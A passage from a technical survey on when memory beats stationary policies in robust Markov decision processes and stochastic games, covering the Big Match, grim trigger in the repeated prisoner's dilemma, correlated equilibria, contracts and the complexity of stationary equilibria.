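Stationary policies can fail even when every move is reversible, not only when stopping is irreversible, as in the Big Match. In the example with two worlds, tossing a coin every time gives a long-run average of 1/4, while a planner who remembers the first outcome averages 1/2. Wang and Si (2025), in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, give a general test for such problems, in which either side can steer the process between any two states whatever stationary policy the other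 uses. A stationary policy is optimal against a fixed adversary exactly when the Bellman equation gives the same average whether the planner or the adversary commits first in each state. If the two averages differ, as 1/4 and 1/2 do here, no stationary policy is close to optimal.

### A clock that fails and one bit that works

The long-run average ignores anything that happens in a finite time, so a planner may prefer a policy that is near-optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025), in *Playing against a stationary opponent*, ask how simple such a policy can be if the opponent has to use a stationary policy. In the Big Match, one coin toss is still enough, since it earns exactly 1/2 per step at every γ. They then give the opponent a third action, passing:

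| | Opponent plays 0 | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player continues | 1 now, and the game goes on | 0 now, and the game goes on | 1/2 now, and the game goes on |
| First player tries to stop | 0 now and at every later step | 1 now and at every later step | 1/2 now, and the game goes on |

The value of the game is still 1/2, but the first player can no longer guarantee it with one coin toss. Suppose the opponent passes half the time and plays 1 otherwise. The first player tries to stop the game with probability 1/2, and the attempt works with probability 1/2, so the game ends with probability 1/4. If it ends, the first player gets 1 forever. Otherwise the first player's payoff averages 1/4, so the expected average is 0.4375.

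The first player therefore needs to try more than once in some runs, but it cannot try too often, because an opponent who always plays 0 would then leave it with nothing. Let N be the number of attempts a policy would make if the game never ended, and suppose the policy ignores the opponent's moves. If the opponent passes with probability q, the game never ends with probability E[qᴺ], the expected value of q to the power N. As γ approaches 1, the first player's average payoff approaches

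(1 − q/2) E[qᴺ] if the opponent otherwise plays 0, and

1 − (1 − q/2) E[qᴺ] if it otherwise plays 1.

These add up to 1, so both can be at least 1/2 only if E[qᴺ] = 1/(2 − q). This has to hold for every q below 1. Since

1/(2 − q) = 1/2 + q/4 + q²/8 + …,

N must be 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8, and so on. This is a geometric distribution.

A policy with two memory states is near-optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. The first player tosses a coin before the first step. If it lands tails, the player continues at every step from then on. If it lands heads, the player tries to stop and, if the game is still running, tosses again. The memory records only whether the player has given up trying to stop. Grand-Clément and Vieille call this policy a two-state automaton. Its memory changes at random and does not depend on either side's actions.

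A time-dependent policy cannot do this, because it chooses separately at each step whether to try to stop, and that choice cannot depend on whether it has already given up. Let c be the probability that it never tries to stop. Against an opponent who always plays 0, its average payoff approaches c. Against one who plays 1 with probability 0.35 and otherwise passes, the game never ends with probability at least c^0.35, so the average payoff approaches at most 1 − 0.675 × c^0.35. If c is at most 0.48, the average payoff against the first opponent approaches at most 0.48. If c is larger, the same bound holds against the second. Every time-dependent policy therefore falls short of 1/2 by at least 0.02.

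This is because the number of attempts varies too little when the attempts are independent. If a time-dependent policy has a probability of 1/2 of making no attempt, it makes at most about 0.69 attempts on average, while a geometrically distributed number of attempts with the same probability of zero averages one. The extra attempts matter against an opponent who nearly always passes.

The geometric distribution also explains why a stationary policy works under discounting. We can treat 1 − γ as the chance that the process ends after each step. At γ = 0.99, the optimal stationary policy tries to stop with probability 1/101 per step, so the first attempt has a 1/2 chance of coming before the process ends. After each failed attempt, the odds of another are almost the same, so the number of attempts is close to geometric. The automaton gives up on its own instead of relying on the process to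 end, so it does not need to know γ.

Grand-Clément and Vieille prove that two memory states are also enough in a larger class of games with one state that the players can leave. These games can end only if the first player's action is in a certain set and the opponent's is in another. The near-optimal policy uses one mixture of actions for a geometrically distributed number of steps and then switches permanently to another. In some of these games, the policy never needs to switch.

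### When the planner has to react

A small change to the game makes it necessary to track the opponent's moves. Suppose passing now ends the game with a payoff of 1/2 forever, whatever the first player does. The value is still 1/2, but Grand-Clément and Vieille show that a policy that does not depend on the opponent's moves cannot guarantee more than 1/3, even if it uses the full history of its own actions.

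The opponent's choice depends on the probability p that such a policy ever tries to stop, assuming the game does not end first. If p is at least 2/3, an opponent who always plays 0 holds the first player's expected payoff to 1/3 or less. If p is at most 1/3, an opponent who always plays 1 does the same. If p is between 1/3 and 2/3, almost all of that probability falls before some step T. The opponent can then play 0 at nearly every step, passing so rarely that it is unlikely to pass before T. With probability at least about 1/3, the first player stops while the opponent is playing 0 and gets 0 forever. Otherwise the opponent eventually passes and the payoff is 1/2, so the expected payoff is at most about 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

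A first player who watched the opponent would see a long run of 0s and keep choosing to continue. The general theorem of Mertens and Neyman guarantees that some policy that reacts to the opponent's moves secures nearly 1/2. So the random memory that worked in the previous game cannot always replace observing what the unknown probabilities produce.

### Learning which world one is in

Uncertainty is often linked across states. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, give the example of patients whose genetic background affects their chances of moving between many states of health. Statistical estimates also create links, because if one estimated probability is far from the truth, the others must be closer for the data to remain plausible.

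Grand-Clément presents a proof that, with linked sets, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard. The proof uses a process with n states, no choices, and a payoff of 1 in one of the states. The probabilities of moving into each state must add up to 1, as must the probabilities of moving out of it. The worst case keeps the process away from the state with the payoff for as long as possible. Deciding whether the process can always take n steps to return there amounts to deciding whether a network has a tour that visits every point exactly once, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

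When the goal is to maximize the long-run average reward, a planner can avoid this calculation by learning. Regret after T steps is T times the best long-run average available in the actual world, minus the total reward the planner has collected. Wang and Si prove that a policy is robust-optimal if its expected regret grows more slowly than T in every possible world.

In each world, the policy's regret per step tends to zero, so it achieves the best average available there. It therefore guarantees the lowest of these best averages, without having to identify the worst world. No policy can guarantee more, because even a planner who knew it was in the least favourable world could not beat the best average there. In the example with two worlds, the planner who corrects its first guess loses 0.5 on average at the first visit and nothing afterwards, so its regret stops growing.

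A planner cannot always learn the transition probabilities in time to use them. In one of Wang and Si's examples, the planner chooses between two actions at the first step. One leads to a payoff of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, but the planner does not know which is which. Any policy loses at least half the achievable average payoff in one of the two possible cases, because the planner cannot reverse its choice after seeing the result.

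To rule this out, Wang and Si assume that every possible world is weakly communicating. This means that the planner can get from any state to any other within some group of states, and that the process eventually leaves all other states for good under any stationary policy. The regret of existing learning algorithms then grows roughly like √T with high probability. The planner can turn such an algorithm into a robust-optimal policy by restarting it over periods that double in length and discarding the old data each time.

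This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The Big Match with a fixed opponent violates it, yet the planner can still estimate p by continuing for 101 steps, then stop if fewer than 51 of them gave a reward of 1. This policy and the single coin toss both guarantee an average reward of 1/2, so the worst-case criterion scores them equally, but when p = 0.9 this policy averages about 0.9 while the coin toss still averages 1/2.

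### The price of learning

A policy can have an optimal long-run average reward even though its total loss grows without limit. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0. A policy that takes the worse action only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has a long-run average of 1, which is optimal, but after a million steps it has collected 1,000 less than a policy that always takes the better action.

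Learning algorithms have a similar problem because they keep exploring. If regret grows on the order of √T, the total shortfall after a million steps is on the order of 1,000 times a constant that depends on the problem. Measured against the guaranteed average, this shortfall persists only in the worst world. In any better world, the planner's average exceeds the guarantee, and the growing surplus eventually outweighs the regret.

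This matters more under discounting, where early mistakes count most. Wang and colleagues construct a learning policy for sets that are independent for each state but not convex, and show that it approaches optimality as γ approaches 1.

For the long-run average, Wang and Si reduce the early losses by starting the planner with a stationary policy that is optimal in the worst world. They divide time into periods of 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, and each period begins with this policy and a new test of whether the observed transitions fit the worst world. The planner applies the test after every step, and if the transitions do not fit, it switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the period.

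The test has to become stricter over time, because a false alarm loses more payoff in a longer period. Period j has 2ʲ steps, so if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the chance of a false alarm in that period is at most 4⁻ʲ, the expected loss from false alarms is at most 2ʲ × 4⁻ʲ = 2⁻ʲ. Over all periods, these losses add up to at most 1. The stricter test is still fast enough, because the expected time to detect a different world grows only in proportion to j, while the length of the period grows as 2ʲ.

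With these settings, the planner's expected total eventually falls short of the guaranteed average by at most 4D/3 + 1, a bound that does not grow with time. Here D is the largest difference that the starting state makes to the worst-case policy's expected total in the worst world. The bound requires the worlds to be weakly communicating and exactly one of them to be worst. It also requires the worst-case policy either to produce different transitions in every other world or to keep returning to every state in the worst one. Wang and Si expect that the shortfall can stay bounded when finitely many worlds tie for worst, if the policy is tailored to them. A bounded shortfall can be impossible with a continuous range of worlds, since even in simple problems of choosing between actions with unknown average payoffs, regret generally must grow at least as fast as log T.

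## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: cooperation that needs memory

The planner in the last section used its memory to learn unknown probabilities. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both agents know every payoff and see every move, so they have nothing to learn. They still need memory to cooperate, because one agent has a reason to cooperate now only if the other's later behaviour depends on what the first does now.

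In each round, the two agents simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. One agent's payoffs are as follows, and the other's are the mirror image:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Nothing changes between rounds, so the game has one state, and a stationary policy is a fixed probability of cooperating. Suppose the other agent cooperates with probability c in every round. Cooperating earns 3c on average and defecting earns 5c + (1 − c) = 1 + 4c, which is 1 + c more. The agent's choice has no effect on later rounds, so its best response is to defect in every round. The same reasoning applies to the other agent, so constant defection is the only stationary equilibrium. Each agent then earns 1 per round, when both could earn 3 by cooperating.

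Knowing the round number doesn't sustain cooperation. If the probability of cooperating depends only on the round number, defecting still earns more in every round. Both agents need memory, because if either ignores the past, the other does best to defect every time, and the first agent's best response to that is also to defect.

### One bit of memory

Now suppose each agent cooperates until either one defects, and defects in every round after that. Game theorists call this policy "grim trigger". It needs one bit of memory to record whether either agent has defected.

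An agent that keeps cooperating earns 3 per round. An agent that defects earns 5 once, and can then earn no more than 1 per round. With discounted totals multiplied by 1 − γ, as in the Shapley operator, defecting is worth

5(1 − γ) + γ = 5 − 4γ.

Cooperating is worth 3 per round. Defecting is worth no more than that when the discount factor γ is at least 1/2, so the policy sustains cooperation. At γ = 0.9, defecting is worth 1.4 per round.

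The calculation covers every possible deviation because each agent is solving a two-state Markov decision process, with the other agent's bit as part of the state. The threat is also credible, because constant defection is an equilibrium, so neither agent would want to call off the punishment on its own. An equilibrium that remains one after every possible history is called subgame-perfect.

If punishment is permanent, one mistaken defection ends cooperation for good. With more memory, the agents can punish a defection by defecting for k rounds and then return to cooperation. A defector gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so cooperation holds if γ + γ² + … + γᵏ is at least 1. At γ = 0.9, one round of punishment is too short, since 0.9 < 1, but two rounds are enough, since 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Punishing for two rounds takes three memory states.

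Cooperation also fails if the agents know which round is last. Both defect in that round whatever has happened before, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A single agent with γ = 0.9 could ignore everything after the first 110 steps and lose almost nothing, but in this game even a very distant deadline prevents cooperation. Gan and Majumdar make this point with a similar game, which ends as soon as anyone defects. In the version without a deadline, their agents can sustain cooperation with stationary policies, because the state records whether anyone has defected.

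### The folk theorem

An agent can always secure 1 per round by defecting. According to the folk theorem, if γ is close enough to 1, the agents can reach in equilibrium any combination of average payoffs that they could produce together and that gives each more than it can secure alone. The subgame-perfect version needs a further condition when there are more than two agents. The theorem got its name because game theorists in the 1950s knew it before anyone had published it.

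Some of these equilibria are very unequal. Suppose both agents cooperate in odd rounds, but in even rounds the first agent defects while the second cooperates. Any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection. At γ = 0.9, the first agent earns 3.95 per round and the second earns 1.58. The second agent still does best to follow the pattern. Defecting in the first round would give it only 1.4, and in an even round it earns 1.42 by continuing and 1 by defecting.

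Constant defection remains an equilibrium too. Memory makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't determine which of the many equilibria the agents will reach.

### A coordinator with private recommendations

Gan and Majumdar study how to find the best equilibrium when a coordinator can advise the agents. At each step of a stochastic game, the coordinator draws a combination of actions and privately tells each agent its own action. The agents then act simultaneously, and everyone sees the actions taken and the next state. The coordinator has its own payoffs, which might be the sum of the agents' payoffs, and it commits to a plan in advance.

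The plan is a correlated equilibrium if every agent always does best to follow its recommendation. This condition is stricter than the coarse correlated equilibrium from the first section, because an agent can disobey after it has seen its recommendation.

Restricting the coordinator to stationary plans lowers the value it can achieve and makes the problem harder to solve. Gan and Majumdar prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a nearly optimal stationary plan. This holds even with two agents, three steps and at most four actions per agent, and even if the agents tolerate small losses from obeying. The result also applies to time-dependent plans, because each state in their construction can occur at only one step.

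The proof starts from a logic problem in which the solver sets variables to true or false to satisfy as many conditions as possible. The game picks one condition at random. An agent can then move the game to a variable that could satisfy that condition, and the coordinator earns something only if an agent does so. There, the coordinator can reward either agent, but not both. Rewarding the first agent corresponds to setting the variable to true, and rewarding the second to setting it to false. The first agent handles conditions that need the variable to be true, and the second handles those that need it to be false.

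With a stationary plan, the coordinator must choose once, for each variable, which agent to reward, so finding the best plan amounts to solving the logic problem. With a general plan, the coordinator can remember which condition came up. If one condition requires x to be true and another requires x to be false, a stationary plan can satisfy only one of them. A general plan avoids this difficulty because the coordinator can reward the first agent in one case and the second agent in the other.

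### Value-set iteration

Gan and Majumdar represent a general plan by the payoffs it promises instead of by a rule for every history. A promise lists the expected discounted total payoff for each agent and for the coordinator. For each state s, they look for the set V*(s) of all promises that some correlated equilibrium can achieve from that state.

Value-set iteration starts with a set for each state that is certainly too large, containing every combination of totals within the possible range. It then removes promises that nobody could keep. A promise v stays in the set for state s if the coordinator can find probabilities π(a) for the joint actions a and promises for the next step that together meet three requirements.

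The new promises, w(a, b, s′), can depend on the recommended joint action a, the joint action b that the agents actually take, and the next state s′. The present payoffs and the new promises must add up to the old promise:

v = Σ π(a) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) w(a, a, s′) ].

Each agent must also do at least as well by obeying as by taking any other action. For agent i, a recommended action and an alternative action, this means

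Σ π(a) [ rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) wᵢ(a, a, s′) ] ≥ Σ π(a) [ rᵢ(s, a′) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a′) wᵢ(a, a′, s′) ],

where the outer sums run over the joint actions that contain this recommendation, and a′ is the joint action a with agent i's part replaced by the alternative. Finally, every new promise must belong to the current set for the state it applies to. It is enough to check one disobedient action at a time, because a promise that survives every update comes with a plan that the agents will also want to follow later.

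In the prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, the initial set allows promises to one agent of anything from 0 to 5, measured in payoff per round. The first update raises the minimum to 0.1, because an agent that defects now gets at least 1 this round, whatever the coordinator threatens for later. After k updates the minimum is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which approaches 1. For example, the first six updates allow a threat to hold an agent to 0.5, and the seventh rules it out.

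The updates also eliminate unrealistically generous promises. They remove a promise of 5 to both agents immediately, because no pair of actions pays both agents 5. The promise of 3 to both survives every update, since the coordinator can recommend cooperation, promise 3 again if both agents obey, and promise 1 if either defects. At γ = 0.4, the updates would eventually eliminate the promise of 3 as well, because defecting would be worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, more than the promised 3.

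### Why the starting set has to be large

Applying the update to the sets V*(s) leaves them unchanged, so they form a fixed point. The Bellman and Shapley equations also describe fixed points, but each has only one solution, whereas this update can have several fixed points. In the prisoner's dilemma, the set containing only the promise of 1 to both agents is a fixed point. If the coordinator can promise only 1 for the future, it cannot reward cooperation, so both agents defect and the update returns the same set.

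Gan and Majumdar show that V* is the greatest fixed point, which contains all the others. Any promise in a fixed point can be kept, because the coordinator can replace it at every step with promises from the same collection of sets. Enlarging the sets never rules out a promise that was possible before, so an iteration that starts from sets containing V* never removes a promise in V*. Each update shrinks the sets or leaves them unchanged, and they converge to V*.

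Starting from a single promise of zero gives the wrong answer in the prisoner's dilemma, because k updates amount to solving a game with k rounds, in which both agents always defect. The values approach 1 per round, even though 3 is possible.

Likewise, only the largest bounded solution to Feinstein and colleagues' equation for problems with several objectives was correct. Gan and Majumdar note that their problem would be a multi-objective Markov decision process without the obedience requirement.

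### Playing from a promise

To carry out a plan, the coordinator picks the promise in the starting state's set that gives it the highest payoff. It solves a linear program to find the recommendation probabilities and the new promises, then draws a recommendation. After the agents act, it looks up the new promise for their actions and the state they reached. It can then discard the history, because it needs only the state and the promise for the next step.

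In the prisoner's dilemma, the promise is 3 for each player until someone defects and 1 afterwards, so it carries the same information as the bit in grim trigger. In larger games the promise can take many more values, but the coordinator still stores only one number per player, however long the game has lasted.

Exact sets can become too complicated to store, so Gan and Majumdar round promises to a grid. They scale payoffs so that discounted totals lie between −1/2 and 1/2, and use a grid spacing of

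ξ = (1 − γ) × min(ε, δ/2).

The coordinator may have to adjust its promise by up to ξ at each step. With discounting, these adjustments add up to at most ξ/(1 − γ), which keeps the coordinator within ε of the best exact equilibrium. An agent's gain from disobeying a recommendation, multiplied by the probability of receiving that recommendation, is at most δ.

With n agents, each state has at most about (1/ξ + 2)ⁿ⁺¹ grid points. Every update except the last removes at least one point, so the process stops. The total time is polynomial in the number of states, the number of joint actions and (1/ξ)ⁿ⁺¹, so it is polynomial in the size of the game when the number of agents, the accuracy and the discount factor are fixed.

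It can still be very slow. With two agents, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the spacing is 0.01 and each state has up to about 1.06 million grid points. Raising γ to 0.99 increases this maximum to about a billion, and using five agents with γ = 0.9 increases it to about 1.1 trillion.

Gan and Majumdar also have a method for games in which only a few agents act in each state. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of agents. The method adds recent states to the current one, because small changes now have little effect on an agent that hasn't acted for a long time. At γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.01, however, it has to track the last 57 states, which gives a ten-state game up to 10⁵⁸ combinations, so the method is far from practical for numbers like these.

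### Why the answer has to be approximate

Without the slack δ, some games have no good solution that uses only rational probabilities. Gan and Majumdar construct a game where the best equilibrium gives the coordinator 1/2, the highest possible value, while every equilibrium with only rational probabilities gives it −1/2, the lowest.

In this game, the coordinator needs two agents to choose "in", and it controls a later random choice that divides the payoff between them. Raising one agent's share lowers the other's. Each agent compares its share with the payoff from staying out, which is an irrational number. Both are willing to choose "in" at only one probability, which is also irrational. If a computer rounds that probability at all, one agent will prefer to stay out. The solution is to allow the plan to leave the agents a small incentive to disobey, while still comparing it with the best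 exact equilibrium.

Gan and Majumdar also state, without proof, that finding a plan within any constant factor of the best is NP-hard if the agents must have no incentive at all to disobey.

This slack is not always necessary when the game has a fixed number of steps. In *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) study a principal and one agent who each see things that the other cannot. The general problem is PSPACE-hard because it includes planning with hidden states. But if, at the end of each step, both sides learn what was hidden, an algorithm can use the sets of achievable values to find a nearly optimal policy that the agent has no incentive to disobey, in time polynomial in 1/ε.

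They also give a learning algorithm for unknown transition probabilities. Over T repetitions of the game, both players' regret grows roughly like T²ᐟ³. Earlier work on a related problem had found that the best stationary policy was hard even to approximate, except when the agent cared only about its immediate payoff. Such an agent doesn't respond to promises, so the principal loses nothing by using a stationary policy, which rules them out.

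### Paying for actions the principal cannot see

*Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* applies the idea of promises to payments. A principal wants an agent to take costly actions but sees only the resulting states. At each step, the principal offers a contract that sets a payment for each possible next state.

In one example, the agent first chooses between two actions. One costs it 1/4 and leads to a state that earns the principal 1, and the other costs nothing and leads to a state that earns the principal 0. Both states lead to the same later state, where the agent chooses between a large and a small effort. A success there is worth 2 to the principal. The large effort costs the agent 1/2 and always succeeds, while the small effort costs 1/8 and succeeds half the time.

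To get the large effort, the principal must pay the agent an amount p for success such that p − 1/2 is at least p/2 − 1/8, so p must be at least 3/4. At p = 3/4, the agent has a surplus of 1/4 after its costs. The principal cannot reduce this surplus because it doesn't see how hard the agent tried.

Under a time-dependent policy, the principal offers the same later contract whichever route the agent took, so it has to pay 1/4 separately for the first action. It earns 3/4 at the first step and 5/4 later, for a total of 2. Under a general policy, the principal can pay nothing at first and offer the later contract only to an agent that took the costly route. The surplus of 1/4 then covers the cost of the first action, and the principal earns 9/4.

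This threat is less credible than the one in grim trigger, because if the agent takes the free route anyway, the principal loses 5/4 by refusing to offer the later contract. The policy works only because the principal can commit to it in advance. Studies that require the principal's contract to be optimal at every state and step rule out such threats, so they need to consider only time-dependent policies.

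To find a good general policy, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. For each state, it considers a grid of promises about how much the agent will earn from then on, and calculates the most the principal can earn while approximately keeping each one. The resulting policy gives the principal at least the optimal value, but because of rounding, the agent could gain up to ε by disobeying.

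A second procedure removes this incentive by replacing each payment p with

(1 − √ε) p + √ε r,

where r is the principal's reward. The agent now receives a small share of what the principal earns, so it has less reason to switch to an action that would hurt the principal badly. The procedure then updates the recommendations to match what the agent will actually do. Over H steps, the principal loses at most (H + 1)√ε. With H = 3 and ε = 0.0001, for example, the loss is at most 0.04.

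The proof that the best time-dependent policy is NP-hard to approximate is a reduction from minimum vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of vertices in a graph that touches every edge.

### Returning a favour

In *History Matters* (2026), Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues study AI agents that can do a task themselves or delegate it to another agent. They argue that an agent's willingness to accept a burdensome task may depend on whether the other agent has cooperated before, even if every agent sees the current state.

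The example has two steps. Agent A can first help agent B, which lowers A's payoff by 0.1 and raises B's by 1. At the second step, B can raise A's payoff by 9 without lowering its own. B also receives 10 with probability 1/2, whatever either agent does. If B helps A only when A has helped, A does best to help, and the average payoffs are 8.9 for A and 6 for B. If B's choice depends only on the current state, A has no reason to help, and B's average payoff is 5.

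The gain is smaller than this comparison suggests. There is also a stationary equilibrium in which B always gives A the 9 and earns 5. Compared with that equilibrium, memory raises B's payoff by 1 and lowers A's by 0.1.

The example also depends on B being exactly indifferent at the second step. If returning the favour lowered B's payoff by even 0.01, B would not do it at the last step, so A would not help. In a game with no known end, B could have a reason to return the favour despite the loss, because A might otherwise stop helping.

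Lu and colleagues propose virtual money as a practical substitute for a full history. Agents pay each other for accepting tasks, and an agent's balance summarises its past dealings. Once the balance is part of the state, a policy that depends only on the state can still respond to past cooperation.

### The economic case for ignoring the past

Despite these benefits of memory, economists often assume that players' choices depend only on the current state. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) defines a Markov perfect equilibrium as a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which players respond only to the parts of history that affect payoffs or available actions from then on.

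Maskin and Tirole show how to derive the relevant state from the game, whereas many models specify it in advance. They group histories as coarsely as they can while ensuring that each player faces the same decision problem after every history in a group, provided the other players also ignore the differences between those histories.

In a broad class of games, a Markov strategy must prescribe the same play after two histories of the same length if each player's payoffs after one are a positive multiple of its payoffs after the other, plus a term that depends only on the other players' current actions. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, earlier rounds only add a constant to each player's total payoff, so a Markov strategy can depend only on the round number. The only Markov perfect equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round.

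This restriction is partly justified on practical grounds. The folk theorem allows so many outcomes that it predicts very little, while Markov perfect equilibrium often leaves only a few. The restriction also lets researchers isolate the effect of a state variable, such as a firm's capacity, without considering punishments and rewards for past behaviour. It leaves fewer parameters to estimate in statistical models, and researchers can test it against data. Maskin and Tirole add that such models are easy to simulate, although finding a stationary equilibrium can be hard in general.

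Maskin and Tirole also argue that Markov policies are the simplest ones consistent with rational behaviour. In grim trigger, each agent pays attention to an old defection only because the other agent does. They call this "bootstrapping", and consider behaviour with and without it equally worth studying. They also appeal to the principle that bygones are bygones, which implies that players should behave the same way in two situations that offer the same choices and payoffs.

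Ariel Rubinstein has questioned whether stationary behaviour is simple. Suppose a bargainer's policy is to demand half of the surplus in every round, but it has demanded 60% in each of the first 17. Under a stationary equilibrium, the other side must still expect a demand for half in round 18. Rubinstein objects that this removes the changes in belief that a model of repeated bargaining should capture. Maskin and Tirole are sympathetic, but reply that his example suggests uncertainty about the bargainer's preferences. In a model that includes this uncertainty, the other side would update its beliefs, and those beliefs would influence its choices.

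Another difficulty is that history counts as relevant if it has any effect on payoffs, however small. Suppose the first defection in the prisoner's dilemma permanently lowered the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 2.999. Whether anyone had defected would then be part of the state, and grim trigger would qualify as a Markov policy. Maskin and Tirole answer that minor causes should have minor effects, so researchers should consider only equilibria of the changed game that are close to Markov perfect equilibria of the original. They prove that such equilibria exist for almost all payoffs. Their restriction would exclude grim trigger, but only for someone who already accepts the principle that minor causes should have minor effects.

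Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, observe that few arguments for Markov equilibria rest on players' incentives. They provide one for games where only one player moves at a time and at most one player can see far into the past. In these games, only Markov equilibria survive when each player's payoffs are subject to small random changes that only that player sees.

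An example is a chain store that faces a new potential competitor in each period. The competitor can enter or stay out, and the store can fight an entrant or accommodate it. Each competitor sees only what happened in the previous period. In one kind of equilibrium, the store fights half the time whatever happened before, which leaves competitors indifferent about entering. They enter more often if the store accommodated the last entrant, and this makes the store indifferent about fighting.

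This arrangement breaks down when there are small private changes in payoffs. Later competitors cannot see what happened before the current period, so the store has no reason to respond to it. A competitor therefore expects the same treatment whatever the store did last time, and enters or stays out according to its own small payoff change. In the only remaining outcome, competitors enter and the store accommodates them.

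The example of returned favours is fragile in the same way. If B had even a slight private preference for one of its two actions at the second step, it would take that action whether or not A had helped. Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma survives small changes in payoffs because, under grim trigger at γ = 0.9, each agent strictly prefers to cooperate before any defection and strictly prefers to defect afterwards. Bhaskar and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to this game, because the agents move simultaneously and each can remember a defection for as long as the other does.

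## Stationary equilibria that exist but are hard to compute

Fink and Takahashi each proved in 1964 that every discounted stochastic game with finitely many agents, states and actions has a stationary Nash equilibrium. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one is easy to find, because both agents defect in every round. For stochastic games in general, computer scientists know of no polynomial-time method and don't expect one to exist, even if any stationary equilibrium will do and even if a coordinator can advise the agents. With a coordinator, a polynomial-time method does exist if the agents can base their actions on the step number as well.

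### The fixed-point argument

Shapley's proof for zero-sum games depends on every matrix game having a single value. Without the zero-sum assumption, a one-shot game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so there is no single value to carry back to the previous step. The proof for general games instead uses a map on pairs (v, x), where v is a guess at each agent's value in each state and x is a stationary policy for each agent. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) describes this map for games in which the agents take turns, and the map extends to simultaneous moves.

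For each agent i, average the payoffs and transition probabilities over the other agents' actions under x, as in the section on best responses. Action a in state s is then worth

Qᵢ(s, a) = (1 − γ) r̄ᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ p̄(s′ | s, a) vᵢ(s′).

The map replaces vᵢ(s) with the largest of these numbers, and the agent's rule in s with any rule that uses only actions that achieve this maximum. If the map can return a pair unchanged, the values satisfy the Bellman equation for every agent, given the others' policies. Each agent's policy is therefore a best response, even when the agent could switch to a general policy.

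Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. The theorem applies to maps that assign to each point of a closed, bounded, convex region a non-empty convex set of points in the same region, as long as these sets do not change abruptly. Values and action probabilities form such a region, and the sets are convex because any mixture of best actions is also best.

The theorem gives no efficient way to find the pair. Applying this map repeatedly may not converge, whereas applying the Shapley operator repeatedly leads to the solution because each application brings any two guesses closer together.

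### A guessing game in one room

A small game illustrates the problem. It is adapted from a construction in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026). Two agents, a controller and a guesser, are in a room. At each step, the controller decides whether to stay or leave, while the guesser guesses which. The guesser earns 1 for a correct guess. The controller earns 1 if the guess is "leave" and 0 if the guess is "stay", whatever the controller does. Once the controller leaves, it earns 1/2 at every later step and the guesser earns nothing more. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the values below are discounted totals multiplied by 1 − γ.

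If the controller always stays, the guesser does best to guess "stay" every time. The controller then earns 0 and would do better to leave. If the controller always leaves at the first step, the guesser does best to guess "leave", and the controller earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. But against a guesser who always guesses "leave", the controller could earn 1 at every step by staying. If the agents took turns choosing a best response, they would cycle through these policies indefinitely.

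In the only stationary Nash equilibrium, both agents toss a coin at every step. The guesser's coin toss makes staying and leaving each worth 1/2 to the controller, and the controller's coin toss makes both guesses equally likely to be right. The controller's best action in the room now depends on what the guesser will do there later, which in turn depends on what the controller will do there.

### Linear programs for one-shot games

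In a one-shot game, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general, but finding a CCE is easy. The unknowns are the probabilities π(a) of the joint actions a. For every agent i and every action b that it could commit to instead, a CCE requires

Σ π(a) uᵢ(a) ≥ Σ π(a) uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ),

where uᵢ is the agent's payoff and a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions. The payoffs are known numbers, so these conditions are linear in π, and a linear program can find a solution. With two agents and ten actions each, there are 100 unknowns and 20 such conditions. A Nash equilibrium also requires π(a) to be the product of separate probabilities for each agent, and that condition is not linear.

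In a stochastic game, the payoff uᵢ(a) must include the value of the next state, which depends on the action probabilities there. For a stationary plan, those probabilities are among the unknowns, so the conditions contain products of unknowns, and a single linear program is no longer enough.

### Circuits made of states

Other methods face the same difficulty. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that approximating a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) to within some fixed error is PPAD-hard, even with two agents who take turns and a discount factor of 1/2. At that discount factor, a payoff ten steps away counts less than a thousandth as much as an immediate one, so the difficulty doesn't come from a long horizon.

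When agents take turns, only one of them has a choice in each state, so a stationary plan has no simultaneous choices to coordinate. A stationary CCE therefore amounts to a stationary Nash equilibrium, and Daskalakis and colleagues' hardness proof for Nash equilibria also applies to CCE.

The proof starts from a generalized circuit, a network of nodes that each hold a number between 0 and 1 and are connected by gates. One kind of gate sets a node to 0 or 1, and another sets it to a weighted sum of two other nodes, cut off at 0 and 1. A comparison gate outputs about 1 if its first input is clearly smaller than its second, about 0 if it is clearly larger, and any value between 0 and 1 if the two are close.

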